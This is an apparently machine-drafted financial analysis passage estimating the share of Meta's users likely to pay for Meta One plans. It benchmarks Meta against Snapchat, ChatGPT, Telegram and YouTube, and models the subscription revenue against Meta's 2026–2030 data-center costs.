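Based on other companies' subscription rates, about 2% of Meta's app users might eventually pay for a Meta One plan, with 1% and 5% as reasonable low and high estimates. The closest comparison is Snapchat, where about 3% of monthly users pay four years after its subscription launched. About 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, but people open ChatGPT because they want a chatbot, while many come across Meta AI in an app they opened to message a friend.

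### Which users to count

The share of users who pay can be twice as high when measured against daily users rather than monthly users. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had more than 30 million paying subscribers in November 2026, according to Ammon News' *Snapchat surpasses 30M paid subscribers* (2026). That was 6.1% of the 495 million people who used the app each day, but 3.1% of the 977 million who used it each month, a figure reported in 星島日報's *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (2026).

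Monthly users are the most practical basis for comparing social apps, since most of them publish that number. Meta publishes only a daily count for its apps as a whole, which Xinhua gave as 3.64 billion for September 2026. The last time Meta reported both, for the end of 2023, it had 3.19 billion daily users and 3.98 billion monthly users, so the daily count was 80% of the monthly one. If that ratio is the same today, Meta has about 4.5 billion monthly users.

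Snapchat has only 51% as many daily users as monthly users. Its subscribers equal 6.1% of its daily users, and the same share of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users would be 222 million subscribers. Applying Snapchat's share of monthly users to Meta's estimated 4.5 billion gives about 140 million. The second method is fairer because Meta's daily audience includes many casual users like those who open Snapchat only occasionally.

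OpenAI reports weekly users for ChatGPT. It must have at least as many monthly users, so the percentage of weekly users who pay is an upper limit on the percentage of monthly users who pay. For example, if ChatGPT had a quarter more monthly users than weekly users, 8.3% of weekly users paying would mean 6.7% of monthly users paying.

### ChatGPT and its $8 plan

OpenAI announced in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, a number that ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026) attributed to Bloomberg. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the number includes business subscriptions and that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, so roughly one in twelve pays.

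The table compares this with two earlier counts. The July 2025 figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025), and the February 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*.

| Date | Weekly users | Paying subscribers | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 700 million | About 35 million on Plus and Pro | 5% |
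| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 50 million consumers | 5.6% |
| February 2026, with businesses | Over 900 million | Over 59 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026, with businesses | About 1.2 billion | Over 100 million | 8.3% |

Including business users, the number of subscribers had risen about 70% since February. Headlines said it had doubled, but the February count of 50 million left out more than 9 million business users.

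The consumer share is a more useful comparison for Meta, because employers pay for business subscriptions and Meta sells Core and Premium only to individuals. OpenAI has not published how many of its paying users in December were consumers. If it still had 9 million business users, 91 million consumers were paying, or 7.6% of weekly users. If business users had tripled to 27 million, the share would be 6.1%.

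Much of the growth probably came from ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month plan with ads. Go is the closest match to Core among the AI plans because it costs almost the same and Meta One subscribers also see ads. *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, Muppidi's article in The Information, reported that OpenAI expected Go to attract new users and draw existing customers away from the $20 Plus plan.

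Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026) gave the details. OpenAI expected Go to grow about 36 times in 2026, to 112 million subscribers, while Plus fell by 80% to about 9 million. Working backwards, Go started the year with about 3 million subscribers and Plus with about 45 million. The number of people on the two plans would therefore rise from 48 million to 121 million. At US prices, their monthly fees would rise much less:

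- before: 45 million × $20 + 3.1 million × $8 ≈ $925 million
- after: 9 million × $20 + 112 million × $8 ≈ $1,076 million

OpenAI expected two and a half times as many subscribers to pay only 16% more in total. A cheap plan can quickly raise the share of users who pay while raising revenue much less, especially when a company already has customers on a more expensive plan who might switch. Meta has less revenue to lose from such switching, because it had never charged for its chatbot before.

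OpenAI also seems to have fallen short of its forecast, even with the best-known chatbot and a price of $8 a month. It expected 122 million consumer subscribers by the end of 2026, but in December it announced only "more than 100 million", a figure that included businesses.

Still, the share of weekly users who pay has risen faster than OpenAI predicted. In late 2025, according to Reuters, the company expected it to reach 8.5% by 2030. It is almost there already, although the December count may include business users the projection left out.

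### Google and Anthropic

Google offers its AI plans through Google One, a subscription that began as extra storage for photos and email. More than a billion people use Google's Gemini app each month, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). On its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google reported 350 million paid subscriptions across the company and said the quarter was the strongest ever for its consumer AI plans.

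Google hasn't reported subscribers to its AI plans separately, so its figures don't give a paying share for Gemini. Dividing Google's total of 350 million subscriptions by Gemini's billion users would give 35%, which is far too high because the total includes people who pay to watch YouTube without ads or to store their photos. Google named YouTube and Google One as the main drivers of that total. Google One alone had 150 million subscribers in May 2025, after seven years on sale, but many of them were paying for storage.

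Google One is more useful as an example of a bundle. A customer who wants space for photos may choose a plan with AI because it costs only a little more, just as someone may buy Core mainly for the app features. These customers raise the share of users who pay, but they might not have paid for AI alone.

The share of Claude users who pay is also unavailable. Faisal noted that no rival had disclosed a paying audience on ChatGPT's scale, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

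### Snapchat

Snapchat is a free messaging and photo app with ads, so it resembles Meta's apps more than any chatbot does. Snap began selling Snapchat+ in 2022. It costs $3.99 a month, the same as Instagram Plus, and has similar features, such as pinning a friend to the top of the chat list or changing the wallpaper. Snap later added Lens+ at $8.99, which includes AI image generation, and Platinum at $15.99, which shows fewer ads.

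Levine (2026), in *Snap Reports Holiday Quarter Sales Beat Despite User Decline*, reported that Snap had 24 million subscribers at the end of 2025, up 71% from a year earlier, which implies about 14 million at the end of 2024. In February, Snap (2026) counted more than 25 million subscribers among 946 million monthly users, or 2.6%. By November, the share had risen to 3.1%. Subscribers grew by 20% in those months and users by only 3%, so nearly all of the growth came from a larger share of users paying. Meta would also need a larger share of its users to pay, because its audience is growing by about 3% a year.

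Part of Snapchat's subscriber growth came from charging for storage that used to be free. In the fall of 2025, Snap limited free storage for Memories, the photos and videos people save in the app, and began charging $1.99 a month for more. Snap had reported almost 17 million Snapchat+ subscribers for the third quarter of that year, so about 7 million of the year's 10 million new subscribers arrived in the quarter after the announcement. Without those 7 million, Snapchat's current paying share would be about 2.4%.

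Meta could use the same method by lowering the free limits on Meta AI. It would probably work less well, because a person with years of photos in Snapchat has a strong reason to pay for storage, while someone who runs out of free AI images can use another app.

Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told investors that AI features had helped Lens+ exceed expectations. Bell concluded in *Snap has more than 30 million paid subscribers* (2026) that "power users" were willing to pay for AI effects. This is encouraging for Core, which sells image and video generation at a similar price. But Snap's 30 million subscribers include people on plans cheaper than Lens+, so the total doesn't show how many people are paying for AI.

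Snap's subscribers pay an average of about $3.33 a month. In February, subscriptions and other direct payments from users were bringing in just over $1 billion a year, or about $40 for each of Snap's 25 million subscribers. The average is below the price of Snapchat+ even though some subscribers are on the two more expensive plans, so many must be paying for storage alone, getting a discount or living where prices are lower.

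### Telegram, X and YouTube

Telegram, a messaging app, launched its Premium plan in June 2022 at $4.99 a month. The plan is similar to WhatsApp Plus and offers larger uploads, faster downloads and special stickers. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced in December 2024 that Premium had more than 12 million subscribers, three times as many as a year earlier. Telegram passed a billion monthly users a few months later, so about 1.2% were paying after two and a half years. The share has probably risen since, because the plan was still growing fast.

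The best-documented subscriber count for X Premium dates from early 2023, when the plan was called Twitter Blue. The Information reported that about 180,000 people in the United States were paying for it, less than 0.2% of monthly users there. Elon Musk had relaunched the plan at $8 only about a month earlier, so the count is an example of early uptake and very little evidence of how many people eventually pay for such a plan.

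YouTube Premium, a much older bundle, removes ads, lets people download videos and includes a music service. In March 2025, YouTube said its Music and Premium plans had 125 million subscribers, including people on trials. By outside estimates, around 2.5 billion people use YouTube each month, so about 5% were subscribers more than nine years after the first version of the subscription went on sale.

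YouTube's share is high for an app people can use for free, especially at a price of $13.99 a month in the United States. The removal of ads, which Meta One doesn't offer, probably explains much of both the share and the price. YouTube's music service also replaces a subscription that many people already pay for, which a WhatsApp sticker pack doesn't do.

The table puts the usable cases together. The shares are percentages of monthly users, apart from ChatGPT's.

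| Service and date | Users | Paying subscribers | Paying share | US monthly price | Time since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly | Over 100 million, with businesses | 8.3% of weekly users, lower for monthly | $8 (Go), $20 (Plus) | Almost 4 years | Faisal |
| YouTube Music and Premium, March 2025 | About 2.5 billion | 125 million, with trials | 5% | $13.99 (Premium) | 9 years | YouTube, outside estimates of users |
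| Snapchat, November 2026 | 977 million | Over 30 million | 3.1% | $1.99 to $15.99 | 4 years | Ammon News, 星島日報 |
| Telegram Premium, December 2024 | About 1 billion | Over 12 million | 1.2% | $4.99 | 2.5 years | Durov |
| Twitter Blue, United States, January 2023 | Not stated | About 180,000 | Under 0.2% | $8 | 1 month | The Information |

Older services tend to have higher shares of paying users, apart from ChatGPT, but they are also the ones that survived. Companies rarely publish subscriber counts for plans that few people bought, so the table probably makes paid plans look more popular than they usually are.

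### What Meta has in its favor

Meta's main advantage is the size of its audience. Telegram's 12 million subscribers were 1.2% of its users, and the same share of Meta's daily users would be 44 million. Meta can also promote the plans without paying for advertising, inside apps that people open every day.

Meta One's prices are low enough to compete. WhatsApp Plus costs $2 a month less than Telegram Premium, and Instagram Plus costs the same as Snapchat+. Core costs $7.99, a cent less than ChatGPT Go, and adds three sets of app features, although nobody outside Meta can compare how much AI use the two plans include.

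Billing is a smaller advantage. Meta already took payments for Meta Verified, and many phone owners have a payment method saved with Apple or Google. But Snap and OpenAI can use the same app stores, so Meta only avoids a problem that a new company might face.

### What Meta has against it

Many of Meta's users live in countries where a few dollars a month is a lot to pay for an app. *Snapchat posts modest user increase in Q3* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Snap earned $11.07 per user in North America in the third quarter of 2026 and only $1.13 per user outside North America and Europe. Most of that money comes from advertisers, who pay more to reach people with more to spend, so the tenfold difference is only an indirect measure of what users would pay.

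In-app purchases are a closer comparison. Americans accounted for 39% of spending in the Facebook app in September 2026. At the end of 2023, when Meta last published regional figures, about 10% of Facebook's daily users lived in the United States and Canada. If the mix of users hasn't changed much, an American spends around six times as much in the app as a user elsewhere. Some of this gap comes from lower prices outside the United States, so the difference in how many people pay is smaller.

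Snapchat's paying share therefore needs an adjustment before it can apply to Meta. In mid-2025, about 42% of Snapchat's daily users lived in North America and Europe, compared with about 24% of Facebook's at the end of 2023. Suppose that people in those two regions are four times as likely to subscribe as people elsewhere, and call the share elsewhere x. For Snapchat,

0.42 × 4x + 0.58 × x = 3.1%, so x ≈ 1.4%.

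With Facebook's mix of countries and the same habits, the total would be

0.24 × 4x + 0.76 × x ≈ 2.4%.

The factor of four is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it very much. Meta's share would be 2.7% with a factor of two and about 2.1% with a factor of eight.

Competition makes it even harder for Meta to sell subscriptions in poorer countries. In India, where Meta has hundreds of millions of users, its Core plan costs ₹549 a month. In late 2025, OpenAI began giving new Go customers in India a free year, and Google arranged 18 free months of its AI Pro plan for customers of Jio, the largest mobile operator. These offers will end, but they suggest that OpenAI and Google didn't expect many Indians to start paying for AI right away.

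Rivals are strong in rich countries too. OpenAI introduced an agent called dots in September 2026, three weeks after Meta announced Muse. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presented the two as direct competitors. On December 2, OpenAI added dots to its $20 ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), so one subscription now includes both a chatbot and a personal agent. Meta's corresponding Premium and Muse Power plans cost $39.99 together, although Muse also has a generous free tier.

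A good free service also limits how many people need to pay. ChatGPT and Gemini have the same problem, so this is no reason to expect Meta to do worse. But Meta can afford to give more away because it earns advertising revenue from the same people.

### What ChatGPT's share means for Meta AI

It makes more sense to apply ChatGPT's 8.3% paying share to the roughly one billion people who use Meta AI each month, since many WhatsApp and Facebook users never use a chatbot. That would give 83 million subscribers, or 2.3% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps every day.

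Even that is probably too high. Meta put its assistant in the search bars and chat lists of apps with billions of users, so a person can become a monthly user by asking it a single question, perhaps by accident. People who use ChatGPT usually had to install it or visit its website. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* claimed that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long in it. OpenAI chose a flattering comparison, which may not count Meta AI's use inside WhatsApp, but people probably do use ChatGPT much more than Meta AI.

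If only a quarter of Meta AI's users were as interested in a chatbot as ChatGPT's users are, and the same 8.3% of them subscribed, Meta would have about 21 million subscribers, or 0.6% of its daily users. The evidence from ChatGPT therefore suggests that about 0.6% to 2.3% of Meta's daily users would subscribe for the AI. Snapchat and Telegram are better guides to how many others will subscribe for stickers, fonts or a list of who watched their Stories.

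### Hostile replies and surveys

When Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One in September 2026, some of the replies were hostile. One proposed that Meta pay its users and leave out the AI. TechRadar's *Can we work out a deal where you pay ME*, published two days after the full launch, took its headline from that reply and suggested that people might rather pay to get rid of Meta's AI than to have more of it.

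These replies are weak evidence about sales. People who dislike an announcement are more likely to reply than people who are mildly interested, and a funny complaint spreads further than news of a purchase. More importantly, Meta doesn't need most people to like the idea. If 2% of users pay, it makes little difference to revenue whether the other 98% are annoyed or indifferent, as long as they keep using the apps.

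Snapchat's storage charge also shows that complaints predict sales poorly. Ammon News described the charge as controversial, yet the number of subscribers jumped soon after Snapchat announced it. The complaints about Meta One concern AI, which the app plans don't include, so they may be better evidence that people would pay for a plan that removed Meta's AI features.

Surveys cover a wider range of people, though they are not about Meta One in particular. In 2025, the technology site ZDNET and the research firm Aberdeen found that only 8% of Americans would pay extra for AI. That year, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that about 3% of the world's AI users were paying for it. The two figures cover different groups, but more people usually say they would pay than actually do, because answering yes doesn't commit them to paying.

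Both are also somewhat out of date. The share of ChatGPT users who pay has risen by more than half since July 2025, at least if business users are counted, and personal agents such as Muse hardly existed when people answered the survey. The surveys are useful mainly as a check on optimistic forecasts. If 8% of people in one of the world's richest countries were willing to pay for AI from any company, a worldwide share of 8% for Meta alone would be very surprising.

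### A low, middle and high paying share

The estimates below are shares of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users, because that is the number Meta publishes. Each is a level Meta might reach after several years.

| Estimate | Paying share | Case it comes from | Paying subscribers at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | Telegram Premium after two and a half years | 36 million |
| Middle | 2% | Snapchat after four years, adjusted for Meta's users | 73 million |
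| High | 5% | YouTube Premium after nine years | 182 million |

Telegram is a good low case. It sells similar features at a similar price, and most of its users are outside the richest countries, so its 1.2% paying share needs no reduction for geography. Rounding that down to 1% allows for Telegram's unusually devoted users. Meta could still do worse, since its 15 million subscriptions in September were 0.4% of daily users even with trials included.

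The middle case assumes that 2% of Meta's daily users subscribe. It starts from Snapchat's rate of 3.1%, which falls to 2.4% with Meta's mix of countries. Excluding people who joined when Snapchat limited free storage would lower the rate by about a quarter, to 1.8%. Adjusting for Meta's larger monthly audience would then raise it by about a quarter, to about 2.3%. That is also the highest rate that ChatGPT's record suggests for Meta AI, although the match is partly luck. Rounding down to 2% partly allows for rivals with better-known chatbots.

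The high case of 5% requires Meta One to become as popular as YouTube Premium without removing ads. Meta would then have 182 million paying subscribers, far more than ChatGPT has now. To get there, Meta would probably need a product that people find much more useful than the current plans, such as an agent that saves them money or several hours a week. If Muse became that product and Meta included it in Meta One, 5% would be possible, but nothing Meta sells today has shown that much demand.

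Meta is unlikely to reach any of these shares quickly. Snapchat+ had a million subscribers about six weeks after launch but didn't reach 14 million, or roughly 1.6% of Snapchat's monthly users, until late 2024. Meta One's first subscriber count was a larger share of its audience than Snapchat+'s, but it came longer after launch and included trials. If Meta One followed Snapchat+'s timeline, it would pass 1% in 2028 and reach the middle estimate around 2030, when many of the servers Meta bought in 2026 will be near the end of their 5.5-year accounting life.

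## Estimates of what subscriptions could contribute

If about 2% of the people who use Meta's apps each day subscribed by 2030, Meta One would take in roughly $4.4 billion a year and leave Meta $2.3 billion after costs. That $2.3 billion would cover 9% of the $25.5 billion a year that the equipment bought in 2026 will cost. If Meta One were as popular as YouTube Premium and had much better margins, subscriptions could cover about half of that cost. But Meta will buy more equipment every year, and subscriptions don't grow fast enough to keep up in any of the cases below.

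### The formula and the gross figures

The yearly contribution is a separate multiplication for each plan, added together:

yearly contribution = sum over all plans of (users × paying share × contribution per subscriber)

Meta has to do the sum plan by plan because one Max customer can contribute dozens of times as much as somebody with Instagram Plus. Outsiders don't know how many people are on each plan, so it helps to start with a single price and ignore costs. If 1% of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users paid $7.99 a month, the price of Core, Meta would collect

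3.64 billion × 1% × $7.99 × 12 ≈ $3.5 billion a year.

Each further percentage point adds $3.5 billion, so a 5% paying share would bring in about $17.5 billion. These gross figures are too high because most subscribers so far have probably bought app plans that cost half as much as Core, and Meta doesn't keep the whole fee.

### How many subscribers it would take

The table shows how many subscribers Meta would need to reach the yearly amount in each of the three tests of recouping: matching 2026's capital expenditure, earning a 10% return on it, and covering its depreciation. The two right-hand columns replace the fee with contributions of $40 a year for Core and $80 for Premium, which are the middle of the estimated range for each plan.

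| Yearly amount | At $7.99, before costs | At $19.99, before costs | Core, after costs | Premium, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | 1.46 billion | 584 million | 3.5 billion | 1.75 billion |
| $34 billion | 355 million | 142 million | 850 million | 425 million |
| $25.5 billion | 265 million | 106 million | 640 million | 320 million |

To match Meta's capital expenditure with Core subscriptions, 40% of its daily users would have to subscribe, ignoring costs, or 96% after accounting for costs. No paid consumer service comes close to either level.

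Covering depreciation looks easier. Before costs, it would take 106 million subscribers paying $19.99 a month, or 2.9% of daily users. ChatGPT has about that many paying subscribers, but many of them pay $8 a month. After costs, Meta would need 320 million Premium subscribers, three times as many. That number could range from 190 million to 910 million, depending mostly on how much computing subscribers use.

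### The bill in 2027 and 2030

The $25.5 billion covers only what Meta buys in 2026, so a forecast for a later year also needs a forecast of Meta's spending. Yicai's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026) reported that in October Meta declined to give a figure for 2027 but said it would keep investing heavily. CFi.CN's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026) reported that analysts expected capital expenditure of $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028.

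Suppose Meta spends $212.5 billion in 2027 and $265 billion in each of the next three years, all of it on equipment that lasts 5.5 years. Count half a year of depreciation in the year of purchase, since the equipment arrives throughout the year. The yearly cost of everything bought since the start of 2026 would then be

- in 2027: $25.5 billion + $19.3 billion ≈ $45 billion
- in 2030: $25.5 billion + $38.6 billion + $48.2 billion + $48.2 billion + $24.1 billion ≈ $185 billion.

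The 2030 figure is a rough extrapolation. If 30% of the money went on buildings that lasted 25 years, the bill would be about $141 billion. If Meta held its spending at $140 billion a year, the bill would be about $115 billion. Both estimates still leave out electricity, staff and rented computing.

Rented computing could be expensive too. According to 新浪财经's *大摩重算Meta这本账* (2026), Morgan Stanley noted in November that Meta was signing contracts with large cloud companies as well as building its own data centers. It also raised its forecast of Meta's 2027 operating expenses by $14 billion, to $227 billion. In July, Meta had expected total expenses of $165 billion to $169 billion for 2026. Even with the $9.9 billion legal settlement Meta recorded later added to the 2026 total, the 2027 forecast is about $50 billion higher.

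### Low, middle and high cases

The cases for 2030 use the paying shares of 1%, 2% and 5% taken from comparable services. Meta One is too new to reach those levels in 2027, so the shares for that year are lower:

- The low case is 0.3%, or 11 million subscribers. This is fewer than the 15 million subscriptions and trials Meta announced in September, and would mean that many trials ended without a payment and few new customers replaced them.
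- The middle case is 0.7%, which would put Meta One on course to pass 1% in 2028, as it would if it followed Snapchat+.
- The high case is 1.5%, close to the share of Snapchat's monthly users who were paying after two and a half years.

All of these are averages over the year. Somebody who subscribes for three months counts as a quarter of a subscriber.

The other input is how much the average subscriber pays, which depends on the mix of plans. The next table applies one plausible mix to the middle case in 2030, when Meta would have 73 million subscribers. In this mix, 70% have an app plan, 25% have Core, 3% have Premium and 2% have Essential, the cheapest professional plan.

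| Plan | Subscribers | Yearly fee | Fees in total | Contribution each | Contribution in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App plans | 51 million | $44 | $2.2 billion | $32 | $1.6 billion |
| Core | 18 million | $96 | $1.7 billion | $40 | $0.7 billion |
| Premium | 2.2 million | $240 | $0.5 billion | $80 | $0.2 billion |
| Essential | 1.5 million | $180 | $0.3 billion | $69 | $0.1 billion |
| Total | 73 million | $66 on average | $4.8 billion | $36 on average | $2.6 billion |

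More than 60% of the contribution comes from people who bought no AI, partly because of the assumed mix of plans and partly because app plans cost little to run.

These are US prices, and many subscribers will pay less, so the middle case uses an average fee of $60 a year and a contribution of $32. The low case uses a fee of $40, about what Snap earns per subscriber, and a contribution of $20. The high case uses Core's full US price of $96 and a contribution of $69, the top of the range for Core.

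| Case | Paying subscribers | Fees before costs | Contribution after costs | Share of $25.5 billion | Share of that year's full bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, low | 11 million | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 2027, middle | 25 million | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 2027, high | 55 million | $5.2 billion | $3.8 billion | 15% | 8% |
| 2030, low | 36 million | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 2.9% | 0.4% |
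| 2030, middle | 73 million | $4.4 billion | $2.3 billion | 9% | 1.3% |
| 2030, high | 182 million | $17.5 billion | $12.6 billion | 49% | 7% |

The full bill is $45 billion for 2027 and $185 billion for 2030. In the middle case, Meta One's contribution almost triples between those years, but its share of the full bill falls because the bill quadruples.

The middle case for 2027 requires fast growth. It assumes $1.5 billion in fees, which is 2.4 times September's annualized in-app spending on Instagram and Facebook, based on Rojas's figures.

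These percentages are slightly too low because the cost of the servers that subscribers use is subtracted from the contributions and also included in the bill. Adding back the computing cost, except for electricity, would raise the middle case for 2030 from $2.3 billion to about $3.1 billion, or 12% of the $25.5 billion bill. The correction is small because most subscribers in this case don't have an AI plan.

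### Muse subscriptions

Muse needs its own estimate because Meta sells it separately. Nobody outside Meta knows how many people pay for it. The only published estimate from its early days is in the headline of Insider Monkey's *Meta's (META) Muse Math*, which put revenue from 10 million paying users at $2.4 billion a year (10 million users × $20 a month × 12 months). About 10 million people had set up Muse by October, so all of them would have had to pay for it to bring in that much.

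Ten million paying users is more believable for 2030, when Muse may be available worldwide, and is the middle case. The low case is 2 million, and the high case is 50 million, the number in Morgan Stanley's scenario, which would be 5% of a billion users. Each 2027 case is a tenth of the 2030 one. If one subscriber in 20 paid $100 a month and the rest paid $20, the average fee would be $24 a month, or $288 a year.

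How much of the subscription fee Meta would keep is mostly guesswork, because it depends on how quickly Meta makes Muse cheaper to run. The low case assumes that computing costs and commission use up the whole fee. The middle case assumes that Meta keeps a quarter of it, and the high case half.

| Muse case | Paying subscribers | Fees before costs | Contribution after costs | Share of $25.5 billion | Share of that year's full bill |
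|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, low | 0.2 million | $0.06 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027, middle | 1 million | $0.3 billion | $0.07 billion | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2027, high | 5 million | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 2030, low | 2 million | $0.6 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030, middle | 10 million | $2.9 billion | $0.7 billion | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 2030, high | 50 million | $14.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 28% | 4% |

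Adding Muse to Meta One raises the total contribution for 2030 to about $3.1 billion in the middle case and $19.8 billion in the high case.

The high case requires about a billion people to use Muse, nearly all of them for free. If a quarter of them used it on any given day, the share Meta reports now, and each daily user cost $3.70 a month after the hoped-for tenfold improvement, Muse would cost about $11 billion a year to run. That is more than the $7.2 billion left from subscriptions, so the $7.2 billion is a poor measure of Muse's profit. Subscriptions wouldn't have to cover the running cost alone, since Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee on purchases made through Muse.

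In the short run, Muse is likely to make the problem worse. 许 (2026) reported in *Meta三季报前瞻* that, before the third-quarter results, Justin Post of Bank of America warned that products such as Muse would use a lot of computing without yet bringing in direct revenue. Post's colleague Savita Subramanian pointed out that forecasts for the big technology companies assumed AI revenue would catch up with capital expenditure in the second half of 2027. Subscriptions can't do much to make that happen at Meta, since even the two high cases for 2027 add up to only $6.7 billion in fees.

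### Which input matters most

The next table starts from Meta One's middle case for 2030, a contribution of $2.3 billion, and changes one input at a time.

| Input and its middle value | Worse value | Result | Better value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying share, 2% | 1% | $1.2 billion | 5% | $5.8 billion |
| Contribution per subscriber, $32 | $20 | $1.5 billion | $69 | $5.0 billion |
| App-store commission | 10 points higher | $1.9 billion | 10 points lower | $2.8 billion |
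| Computing cost of each AI subscriber | $1 a month higher | $2.1 billion | $1 a month lower | $2.6 billion |
| Daily users, 3.64 billion | No growth | $2.3 billion | 4.1 billion | $2.6 billion |

The paying share has the widest range, followed closely by contribution per subscriber. Improving either one alone brings the result to at most $6 billion. The high case reaches $12.6 billion only because both improve together, and they may well move in opposite directions. A price cut would attract more subscribers but reduce the contribution from each, as OpenAI expected when it introduced its $8 plan.

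Commission and computing cost both reduce the contribution per subscriber, so their rows show how much Meta could gain by lowering them. Persuading customers to pay on the web would be worth more than a large reduction in computing cost, at least while most subscribers have app plans. User growth has little effect. Growth of 3% a year would bring Meta to about 4.1 billion daily users in 2030 and add $0.3 billion.

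Moving people to more expensive plans also raises the contribution by less than it raises fees. If a tenth of the 73 million subscribers switched from an app plan to Core, fees would rise by about $380 million a year, but the contribution after costs would rise by only $60 million. If the same people switched to Premium instead, the contribution would rise by about $350 million.

How much Meta spends on data centers affects the answer more than anything it does with its subscription plans. Going from one year's purchases to the full bill for 2030 multiplies the cost by seven, while the best value in the table multiplies the contribution from subscriptions by two and a half. If the equipment lasted only three years, the $25.5 billion cost would rise to $47 billion, and subscriptions would cover 5% of it in the middle case.

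### What banks and commentators expect

Banks have published higher estimates than the middle case. Most of the difference comes from assuming more subscribers, and sooner.

Evercore ISI, an investment bank, has given the clearest assumptions. TMGM's *Evercore Reiterates Outperform Rating on Meta, Sees Strong Potential in Subscription Business* sets out its estimates for 2028:

| Type of plan | Paying share | Monthly fee | Revenue | Operating profit |
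|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp Plus | 2% to 4% | Not stated | $5 billion to $10 billion | $3.5 billion to $7 billion |
| Meta One AI plans | 2% to 3% of about 1 billion monthly users | $9.99 | $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion |
| Business plans | 5% to 10% of about 200 million accounts | $19.99 | $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion | $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion |

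The ranges add up to between $9.8 billion and $18.4 billion of revenue. Evercore summarized this as more than $10 billion of revenue, near the bottom of that range, and more than $5 billion of profit. A $5 billion profit would be about a fifth of the $25.5 billion, twice what the middle case reaches two years later.

Evercore's profit margins, 70% for the app plans and 50% for the others, are close to the estimates used here. Its estimate of $5 billion in app-plan revenue is harder to explain. Two percent of Meta's daily users is 73 million people, and each would have to pay $5.72 a month to bring in that much, but no app plan costs more than $3.99. Evercore may have expected many people to buy more than one plan, or counted each app's users separately.

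Truist, another bank, expected more than 360 million subscribers and about $20 billion a year within five years. Khan (2026), in *Meta is building a new $20B business, Truist says*, gave the breakdown as an estimated $10 billion from Instagram Plus, about $6.5 billion from Meta AI, nearly $2.8 billion from Facebook Plus and $2 billion from WhatsApp Plus. Stocktwits' *META Stock Rebounds Overnight* also reported the estimate and put subscriptions at roughly 5% of Meta's sales.

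If 360 million subscribers were all different people, they would be almost 10% of Meta's daily users, about twice YouTube Premium's share. The estimate also leaves little room for discounts. At full US prices, the three app plans would need about 323 million subscriptions to bring in what Truist expected. The other 37 million subscribers would then have to pay an average of nearly $15 a month for Meta AI. Instagram Plus would need 209 million subscribers at $3.99 a month to bring in $10 billion, and more with lower prices in countries such as India.

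If Truist's estimate were right and Evercore's margins applied, Meta would keep $13 billion to $14 billion, slightly more than the high case and about half of the $25.5 billion.

PostToday's *มาอีกเจ้า Meta One แผนสมาชิกแบบใหม่ สู่ AI Agent บนโซเชียลมีเดีย* (2026) cited an unattributed forecast of $13.5 billion from Meta One by 2028. The article also appears to mistake the American share of in-app spending on Instagram (32%) and Facebook (39%) for the subscriptions' share of each app's revenue, so the forecast doesn't deserve much weight.

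The remaining estimates are multiplications with assumed inputs. They are useful for scale but aren't predictions.

| Estimate | Year | Subscribers | Average monthly fee | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Monkey, Muse only | Not stated | 10 million | $20 | $2.4 billion |
| Middle case, Meta One | 2030 | 73 million | $5 | $4.4 billion |
| The Next Web, Meta AI only | Not stated | 50 million | $7.99 | $4.8 billion |
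| Evercore | 2028 | Varies by plan | Varies by plan | Over $10 billion |
| Morgan Stanley's scenario | 2028 | 50 million | $20 | $12 billion |
| PostToday | 2028 | Not stated | Not stated | $13.5 billion |
| Truist | 2030 | Over 360 million | About $4.60 | About $20 billion |

The Next Web expected subscriptions to take years to become a significant percentage of Meta's business, even if the rollout succeeded. The banks' estimates are broadly consistent with that. The $10 billion Evercore estimated for subscriptions would be about 3% of the $370 billion in revenue it forecast for Meta in 2028.

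Rising costs could easily cancel such a gain. In November, Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of Meta's costs and cut its forecast of 2028 earnings per share by 11%, to about $32.50, though it still recommended the stock. That cut of roughly $4 a share is more than the $3.17 that 50 million subscribers would add in the bank's scenario.

### The case for a much larger total

The cases above mostly describe Meta selling inexpensive extras to a small share of a very large audience. Subscriptions could contribute far more if Meta sold expensive plans to people who got obvious value from them. The best candidates are agents, subscriptions for businesses, and glasses.

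An agent can justify a higher price than a chatbot because it does work the user would otherwise have to do. The early signs from Muse are good. Zuckerberg said on the October call that its daily use was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's text-based social app, when Threads started. A subscription business also needs users to stay, and retention among Muse's earliest users seemed to improve the longer they had it.

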